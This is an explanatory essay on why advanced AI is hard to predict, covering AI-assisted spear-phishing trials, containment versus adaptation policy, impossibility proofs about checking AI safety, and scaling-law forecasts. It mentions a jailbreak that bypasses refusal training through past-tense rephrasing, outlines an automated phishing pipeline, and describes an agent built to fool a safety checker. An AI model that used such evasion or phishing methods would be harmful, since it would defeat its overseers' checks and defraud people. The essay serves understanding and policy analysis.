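# The unpredictability of advanced AI, and whether societies should contain it or adapt to it

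## The problem and the possible responses

Advanced AI is unpredictable in that developers, users and governments cannot reliably say in advance what a new system will be able to do, how it will behave once people use it, or how its spread will affect society. "Advanced AI" means AI systems that approach or exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks. In older safety-critical industries, a product often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability before anyone may sell it. Computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for AI because of how developers make the systems.

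### How developers make and test AI models

Conventional software consists of instructions written by programmers, who can read them to find out why a program did something. Modern AI models are made differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect an enormous body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, a network of simple processing units works through the data, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The connection strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training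 it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They then build the model into a product, adding features such as filters and web access, release it, and continue to monitor it.

Developers choose the data, the training objective and the amount of computing power, but they don't write the rules by which the finished model works. Its abilities come from many small adjustments to its weights during training. The objective is often only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, which only partly overlaps with its developers' aim of accurate and helpful answers. Developers also can't simply read the model's abilities from its weights, because the information is spread across so many of them that researchers often can't trace how an input leads to an output.

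So they test the model by giving it exam questions, programming tasks or requests for dangerous information and examining its responses. These tests are useful, but they can miss changes in behaviour. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same as the originals on standard tests.

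Unpredictability is riskier in an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Developers make an agent by connecting a model to a memory, a web browser or the controls of a computer, and adding software that lets it plan and act. A chatbot's mistake appears on a screen, where a person can catch it, but an agent may have acted on a mistake before anyone looks.

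An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of this with the downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards. There are still good reasons to publish. Researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, small firms can adapt it to a minority language or a specialised job, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. In the data available to Bengio and colleagues at the end of 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

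### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People call AI "unpredictable" in quite different situations. Sometimes they know what could happen and can estimate the odds, which is risk in the strict sense. One example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages try to get people to click a link or give up a password. Researchers can measure how often it works by sending harmless versions. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 7,741 recipients at a university. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, compared with 10.0% for emails that AI models had tailored to the individual.

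Even these odds hold only for the setting in which they were measured. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 101 participants, in which 12% of the control group clicked, compared with 54% of those who received fully automated, personalised emails. In both trials, personalised AI emails drew far more clicks than the comparison messages. But the click rates differ between the trials by a factor of five, so they give an employer little more than a range for how many of its own staff would click.

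In other cases, people can name the outcome but cannot say how likely it is. This is uncertainty, and the standard example is AI help with biological weapons. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. This is far from showing that the models would. An attacker would also need materials, and Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to assess how much the difficulty of getting them still holds people back.

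Ignorance means that people cannot even list what might happen. Current examples are hard to give, because an outcome that someone can describe no longer qualifies, but past surprises show the pattern. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers found that they could get round this training by rephrasing the request in the past tense. Until someone tried this, nobody had a reason to test for the weakness. Now anyone can measure how often the trick succeeds, so the weakness has moved from ignorance to something close to risk.

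The distinction affects what a society can sensibly do. When the odds are known, it can compare the cost of a safeguard with the losses the safeguard would prevent, and an insurer can set a premium. For a biological weapon, there are no agreed odds to use in that comparison. Nobody can design a specific defence against a danger that nobody has thought of, so a society can only hold the technology back in general or prepare in general.

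### From development to impact

An unexpected AI ability that appears in a laboratory has not yet harmed anyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to damage into five steps. In development, someone creates the capability. In diffusion, it becomes available to users. In use, someone applies it in a way that could cause harm, whether on purpose or by accident. The initial harm is the first harmful event that results. The impact is the further damage, such as deaths, financial losses or weakened national security. The paper illustrates these steps with spear phishing, which is phishing with messages tailored to each victim, and the recent trials provide figures for this example.

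Nothing looks sinister at the development step, because the same ability lets a model write a fluent, friendly email about a current project for an office worker or for a thief. As for diffusion, Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who avoids commercial AI services and runs downloadable models on his own machines. They used versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. No company can see such an attacker's requests or cut him off.

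The trial used an automatic procedure. Software searched the web for each person's email address and fetched the first five results. AI models then picked out the personal details, condensed them into a profile, and wrote a message to fit it. Each email cost about $0.03. Without AI, an attacker has to research each target by hand, which is why tailored messages, known as spear phishing, used to be rare. Czybik and colleagues cite an industry study that attributes only 0.1% of phishing emails, but 66% of data breaches, to spear phishing.

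In this example, Bernardi and colleagues define the initial harm as the criminal gaining access to the company's sensitive information. The trial stopped short of that and counted clicks. Emails that people had tailored by hand had a click rate of 24.2%, well over twice that of the AI-tailored ones. The AI-tailored emails beat generic emails by a similar margin whether a person or a model had written the generic text, so the models contributed cheap personalisation, not especially good writing. Estimates of the gain over generic emails differ slightly. The paper gives a factor of 2.74, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, gives 2.4 in *AI Goes Phishing*, and the rounded click rates work out at about 2.6. BIFOLD also gives reasons to think that real attacks would do better: the models were simple, and the participants had received security training and knew in advance that they were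 part of a study. Heiding and colleagues found no gap between AI and human emails, with a click rate of 54% for each.

The data on impact are poor. Bernardi and colleagues imagine a thief who sells an arms manufacturer's files to a foreign state, which then copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses. More often the damage is financial. The FBI's report on online crime in 2025 was the first to include AI-assisted offences. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, it counted US$893 million in losses from over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI. That is about 4% of the $21 billion total reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The bureau warned that the AI figure may be too low, which seems likely, since victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote an email.

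Most of that AI figure, $632 million, came from investment scams. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre for online crime, separately lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, a type of fraud carried out through business correspondence, but that total includes cases that didn't involve AI. None of these figures isolates the losses from AI-written phishing. So even though researchers can measure precisely how likely people are to click, estimates of the chance of serious damage still depend largely on judgement.

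### Where the responses act

A society can step in at any point along this path. The measures in the table follow Bernardi and colleagues and a blog post by one of them, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which works through the example of phishing for financial scams.

| Step | Response | A measure against AI-written phishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Containment | The developer trains the model to refuse requests for fraudulent emails |
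| Diffusion | Containment | The company keeps the weights private and bars customers who break its terms |
| Use | Adaptation | Employers make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | Adaptation | Email providers improve spam filters, and employers train staff to spot fakes |
| Impact | Adaptation | Insurance or compensation schemes repay victims |

Containment means keeping an AI system, a capability or AI development itself within set limits. It acts on the first two steps, and Bernardi and colleagues call such measures "capability-modifying". Societal adaptation means reducing the harm from a capability through changes outside the AI system, while taking the capability's existence and spread as given. It acts on the last three steps, by making harmful use harder, blocking the harm, or repairing the damage. Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches to climate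 policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

Whether a measure counts as containment or adaptation depends on whether it changes an AI system's abilities or availability, not on how strict it is. A prison sentence for AI-assisted fraud and a rule that keeps AI out of certain high-stakes decisions are both adaptation, because they change neither. Some measures serve both purposes. Releasing a model to a few users first and to everyone later restricts its diffusion, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend this because it gives the rest of society time to adapt.

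Containment can now do little against phishing, because capable models are already on thousands of private machines and a request for a friendly note about a colleague's project looks innocent. The advice from Czybik and colleagues therefore all concerns later steps: putting less personal data where a search can link it to an email address, teaching staff about personalised attacks, and limiting the damage when someone clicks anyway. Containment would be more practical for a capability that only two or three companies possess and that has few innocent uses.

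Precaution is a rule for deciding when to act. It allows a government to restrict an activity at any step in the chain before anyone has demonstrated harm. It is one answer to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose useless or damaging rules, while one that waits for proof leaves people exposed in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt. A society is resilient when its institutions can spot a new threat, choose a response and carry it out, including for threats nobody anticipated.

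When nobody can reliably foresee what advanced AI will do, how far should societies restrict what developers build and release, and how far should they instead assume that powerful capabilities will spread and prepare to live with them?

Few authors propose pure containment or pure adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation as a complement to restriction, and object that efforts to manage the most advanced systems concentrate heavily on the systems themselves. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat resilience as a further layer of protection in case technical safeguards fail. The dispute is mostly about emphasis, timing, and which harms are at stake.

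Restriction is most practical while few organisations can build a given model, and that period can be short. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020; two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. But adaptation can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms became widely known. A temporary restriction might give societies time to adapt, or it might end before they are ready.

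A bank can refund a customer who lost money to a fraudulent email, and the customer can be more careful next time, but no later response can help someone killed by an engineered disease. Bernardi and colleagues concede that some risks may threaten permanent damage if a path to harm stays open even briefly. The case for acting on the first two steps is strongest for these risks.

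## Whether a more intelligent system can be predicted in principle

As tests improve, developers may get better at predicting what their AI systems will do. Some researchers argue that this progress has a limit, because people cannot predict a system more intelligent than themselves, and a few have offered proofs. If they are right, societies cannot wait for the science to mature before deciding how far to restrict AI or adapt to it. How much the proofs establish depends on what someone wants to predict.

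### Predicting moves and predicting results

The idea that people can't predict exactly what an agent smarter than they are will do goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can't work out what a much smarter character would do. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, states the general rule that anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do would already be that smart.

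The entry's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew that it would play to win. Arbital calls this combination of less confidence about an agent's exact actions and more confidence about the final result "Vingean uncertainty".

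Information theory can measure the difference between predicting a system's actions and predicting their outcome. The surprise of an event, in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one quarter carries two. If a novice playing a chess engine considers its 30 legal moves equally likely, whichever move it makes carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of surprise. If he gives the engine a 99% chance of winning, its win carries only about 0.01 bits.

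A better player could narrow down the moves. A post on the chess site Lichess explains that the average surprise is highest when all the options are equally likely, so 30 moves can carry at most 4.9 bits on average. The figure for the win leaves out the one game in a hundred that the engine fails to win, a result that carries 6.6 bits. Averaged over both possibilities, the result carries about 0.08 bits, still only about one-sixtieth of the figure for the move.

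Arbital adds a thought experiment to show that this isn't ordinary randomness. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the novice's own probabilities for Deep Blue's move. The novice then has the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but he should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, it has probably found something he missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered. His confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing how his opponent chooses moves rather than from predicting each one.

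In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To do so, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads. A reader commented that the same is true of a thermostat, since people can predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will switch on. This kind of prediction requires a known target and a system able to reach it, but the system need not be intelligent.

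Chess makes both conditions easy to meet, because the rules define a win and limit what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Both conditions are harder to meet for advanced AI. Its training objective may differ from what its developers want, and an AI agent with internet access has no short list of legal moves. Even people who are sure that an AI system has a harmful goal may be unable to describe how the system would pursue it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives this as the reason concrete disaster scenarios are so hard to write.

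Observers can fail to infer a system's goal from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows why by constructing two models of the world that fit exactly the same observations but lead to opposite decisions when someone changes one condition. An observer who has watched an AI system only under the old conditions can't know which model guides it. But if the system is competent, the observer may still be able to rule out some decisions that would clearly serve its goal badly. The paper calls this "weak predictability".

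### Yampolskiy's proof

Vinge's rule became an explicit proof in the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He defines superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and argues by contradiction:

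1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. The supposition must therefore be false.

The words "precisely and consistently" make the conclusion weaker than it sounds. The proof shows only that no one can predict every decision exactly, so anyone who tries will fail to predict at least one. A person who correctly predicted 999 decisions out of 1,000 would not contradict the proof. The remaining decision could be disastrous, but the proof does not show that unpredicted decisions are common or dangerous.

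Yampolskiy says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that his result limits how good it can get. He doesn't calculate the limit, but suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Unpredictability can have other sources too. He quotes Yudkowsky's observation that an AI system less capable than a human could also be unpredictable if it searched among options that people find hard to handle.

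The second step is doubtful when the predictor has tools. Suppose an engineer runs an exact copy of the system on the same inputs and reads its decision. She has predicted the system perfectly, although the copy did all the computation. If the copy counts as part of the predictor, the predictor can match the superintelligence without contradiction, because the definition compares the superintelligence only with people. If the copy doesn't count, the proof applies only to people working without such help. The engineer may not know the inputs in advance, and running the copy might be dangerous, but the proof doesn't depend on these practical obstacles.

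The third step assumes, often wrongly, that a person who can foresee a choice could also have come up with it. A court reporter who has followed a judge for twenty years may predict her rulings well from patterns in her past decisions, without being able to write one of her judgments. But he couldn't predict a new legal argument of hers in full without working it out himself. The step is therefore convincing for original solutions to hard problems but not for routine choices. This fits Yampolskiy's remark that unpredictability is most pronounced in novel domains.

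The definition in the fourth step compares a superintelligence with single people, so the proof doesn't cover a hundred specialists with computers, who may foresee things together that none of them could foresee alone. The proof does show that one unaided person can't foresee every action of a system smarter than they are, just as a chess novice can't foresee every move a grandmaster makes.

Vinge had gone further and wrote of a horizon beyond which people could predict nothing. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson gathered responses to Vinge's ideas in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and Yampolskiy quotes two of the objections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if several superintelligent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that a superintelligence's creators could influence its values, which would then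 shape the world, so someone who knew which values the creators were likely to hold could narrow the future down to a fairly small number of possibilities.

The physicist Michael Nielsen made the more modest point that people can at least rule out some futures, such as those that the laws of physics forbid. Yampolskiy cites the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

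Nielsen's exclusions are dependable, but they don't rule out most of the feared harms. An engineered disease, for example, breaks no law of physics. Bostrom's forecast would be far more informative, but it depends on developers giving the system the values they intend, which they have no reliable way to confirm.

### The halting problem and the harm checker

A different argument, from the theory of computation, doesn't depend on comparing intelligence. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Running a program won't always reveal which kind it is, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

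Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. In outline, suppose that someone has written a checker that can do this. A programmer can then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs for ever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run for ever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

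Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to nearly everything a program might do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as ever printing the number 7, no general method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers only behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that a general method can still answer some questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 internal states. Safety concerns what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

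Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, work through the case of harm:

1. Suppose a checker called Harm can always say correctly whether a given program, with given data, will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then performs an action that harms humans.
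3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms humans if T halts, and otherwise doesn't.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

This covers programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

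But they define containment narrowly, as a control strategy that stops the system from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. An operator who blocks every action doesn't have to predict anything. They discuss sealing an AI system inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, but object that people would then lose the system's benefits. They prove that no algorithm can always separate harmful actions from harmless ones. This doesn't prove that a superintelligence cannot be contained, despite the paper's title.

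### One checker for all programs, or one program built for checking

The best-known reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about the particular program they are about to release. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

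This distinction isn't quite enough, because one particular program can be as hard to predict as all programs together. If a program can simulate any other, no method can determine for every input whether that program will halt. CSER's more important point is that engineers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER points out that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work on.

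The assumption that an AI system can run arbitrary programs is more realistic for AI agents. An agent with access to a computer can write and run its own programs, and much of its usefulness depends on this. Its developer could still isolate those programs and stop each one after a fixed time. The halting problem would then no longer apply, because anyone could find out whether a program finishes within the limit by running it for that long.

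Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as people want. They conclude that developers should build a guarantee of this behavior into the system's architecture, along with a constraint that makes the system always finish in a finite number of steps.

Knowing that an agent always halts isn't enough to guarantee that a checker can predict whether it is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that for any safety checker there is an agent that always halts and that the checker gets wrong. In a construction similar to Turing's, the agent runs the checker on its own description. If the checker predicts that the agent is unsafe, the agent makes only safe requests, and if the checker predicts that it is safe, the agent makes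 an unsafe one. The agent needs enough time to run the checker, so a short enough time limit would defeat this particular construction.

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could test a time-limited program on every input it can receive, but there would be too many inputs to test in practice. A 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10⁹⁶ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

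Software engineers get around this with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification without testing every input. CSER cites a verified operating system as one of the method's successes. But Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world as input, and people would want to use it on problems like epidemics and climate change.

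This is a serious objection, but it concerns a trade-off between safety and usefulness rather than what algorithms can do. The restrictions that make a system easier to verify may also make it less useful. Current AI models are also far from what CSER has in mind, since developers train them instead of writing rules that an engineer could check. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

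According to Alfonseca and colleagues, a checker's error rate can be very small but never zero. A cautious checker can still avoid approving any harmful program by approving only those it can prove safe, provided its definition of harm is right, but it will refuse some harmless programs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that better proof methods can't eliminate all of these mistaken refusals. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses the theorem to argue that, in any adequate formal framework, some safe AI systems can't be proved safe.

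Defining harm may be the harder part. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that programmers could write a perfectly reliable set of control rules. Nobody has written such rules for harm in general, although narrow substitutes such as "never transfers money" are much easier to specify.

### Predicting at a coarse grain

Yampolskiy also appeals to computational irreducibility, a concept from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its future state, so finding its state after a million steps requires working through all of them. If advanced AI is like this, the only way to find out what a system will do would be to run it.

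This applies to the exact state of a process, but people often need to know much less. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested the idea on cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for another rule that would correctly predict the blocks' values.

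Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and recorded a group as 1 only when all three cells were 1. The groups then followed rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state. Someone using rule 128 loses the fine detail but can still predict how the larger structures decay. The method worked for 240 of the 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether it failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or for lack of computing power.

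The results are weaker for processes known to be irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with a proof of irreducibility, and the easily predictable version found for it was trivial, because it only predicts the absence of a pattern that rule 110 never generates. However, combining rule 110 with rule 128 produced an irreducible automaton with informative large-scale behaviour. Irreducible processes can therefore allow useful predictions, but they aren't guaranteed to.

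A coarse prediction about an AI system might be that it will stay within its budget, without specifying which purchases it will make. Such predictions are less suited to some harms that depend on details. A forecast of the system's typical behaviour could easily miss a single email that reveals a password, though that email can matter more than the thousand ordinary ones around it.

### What the proofs mean for policy

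A government could not enforce a law that required one automatic test to certify every AI system correctly, no matter how the system was built. It could instead require developers to build systems that they can prove specific claims about, such as that a system has no network connection or shuts down after an hour. A regulator could refuse permission when the developer has no proof. The theorems don't rule out this policy, but it would keep some harmless systems off the market, and the proven claims might cover only a small part of what people mean by safety.

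Regulators also can't expect a full list of a system's future actions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes this point about an agent that designs a successor and has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Hospitals similarly hire surgeons without knowing every cut they will make, relying on their training, their record and the limits on what they may do. An AI system's record is a weaker guide if the system will work in conditions nobody has observed, so limits on what it can do become more important.

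The theorems don't by themselves justify a ban on advanced AI. They apply equally to ordinary software, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war. People use their phones anyway because they are confident, for practical purposes, that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say computability theory can't settle the question. The case for treating advanced AI differently has to be based on how it behaves and how much damage it could do.

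The proofs also do not show that adaptation is better than containment. A perfect filter for harmful actions is impossible, but a government can prohibit a system, or a company can keep it off the internet, without predicting each of its actions. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe, but that people can still make it safer. A society that uses advanced AI therefore accepts some risk, and people need evidence about actual systems to estimate how large that risk is.

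## Forecasting what the next AI models will be able to do

Before developers train a large language model, they can estimate quite precisely how well it will predict text. They are much worse at estimating whether it will be able to do a particular task, such as adding three-digit numbers or breaking into a computer. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this contrast.

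### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Developers measure a language model's prediction error by its loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The same formula measures a novice's surprise at a chess move. A lower loss means better predictions.

As developers use more computing power, the loss falls along a curve called a scaling law. It is a power law:

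*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the model's loss on text it did not see in training, and *C* is the amount of computation used to train it. *E* is a floor that the loss cannot go below, because text is partly random. The positive constant *a* sets the curve's height, and the positive constant *b* sets how fast it falls. Researchers find both by fitting the curve to smaller models. When the loss is far above the floor, *E* makes little difference, so the curve is close to a straight line with slope −*b* on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

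If *b* is 0.05 and we ignore *E*, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Because the loss falls steadily, a developer can train several small models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a model that would cost too much to build as an experiment. Similar laws hold for the size of the model and the amount of training data. Ganguli and colleagues compare computation, model size and data to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because too little of one limits the result. They argue that being able to predict a model's loss makes large investments less risky and so speeds up development.

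Particular abilities can improve sharply as models get larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

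Ganguli and colleagues compare forecasting a model's performance to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of all text, so a model can become far better at it without visibly changing its average loss. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, though, so the GPT-3 figures can't show whether accuracy jumped or rose steadily between those sizes.

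An ability can also go unnoticed in a finished model. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players then discovered that the right inputs would get the model to discuss any topic, which the game's makers could not have predicted from a scaling law.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if models perform no better than chance at it until their size or computing power passes some threshold, then suddenly do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the idea and the dispute that followed. Examples of emergent abilities include multi-step reasoning and translation from only a few samples. If dangerous abilities emerged in this way, a developer could test a series of small models, find nothing, and then build a large one that had the ability.

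Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the models. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When they used a more gradual measure, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct piece of the answer, the jumps became smooth curves.

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model that has been improving steadily can seem to gain an ability suddenly. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability *p*¹⁰. At 50% accuracy per step, it almost never succeeds. At 80% it solves about 11% of such problems, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%.

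This explains how steady progress can look like a leap, and why forecasters should measure accuracy on each step. Final scores are still hard to forecast. A researcher who expects 90% accuracy per step, give or take five percentage points, has to allow for anything from 20% to 60% on the whole problem.

People may also care about the final marks themselves. If one failed step stops a computer intrusion, an attacker gains nothing from getting the other nine right. The threat to potential victims would then have a real threshold, even if the underlying skill had grown gradually. The simple formula can also understate the attacker's chances. Suppose an AI agent gets 80% of steps right, notices every failure and tries once more with the same odds. It then completes 96% of steps and about 66% of ten-step tasks, instead of 11%. The critique also doesn't help forecast abilities that nobody has thought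 of, because nobody knows which steps to measure.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Researchers have since tried to forecast task scores directly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews this work, including studies from 2024 and 2025, and describes scaling laws for task scores as "substantially noisier and less reliable" than those for loss. One reason is that post-training can change a model's scores considerably without extra pre-training computation. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computation when answering. Laws that relate pre-training computation to loss do not account for either source of improvement.

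*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the score that the better models reach after post-training, for a given amount of pre-training computation. This boundary is a sensible measure for a government worried about a dangerous skill, because a model near it might be dangerous even if the average model is harmless.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale, while scores on others level off or get worse. They concluded that no simple family of formulas fits all the tasks, and trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual pieces of text to predict the model's later accuracy. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for scaling laws that assume an S-shaped curve. It also worked for model families and tasks absent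 from its training data.

These small errors suggest that much of the apparent unpredictability comes from using the wrong formula. But the method extends a curve of past results, so it needs an existing test and a record of models' accuracy on it. Developers don't have these for most of the things a model might do.

### How forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptionally accurate record. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other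 AI tests, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Four results all came sooner than expected, which is better evidence of a bias than a single result with a 2.3% chance, since events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The participants expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, on AI and other subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts gave much more accurate predictions, but still not better ones than the rule.

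The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts every month. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts underestimated the pace of progress, but by less than the percentages suggest.

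One-year forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates 421 people's predictions of the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters with experience in AI were early in their careers, and half of all the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Test | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
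| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

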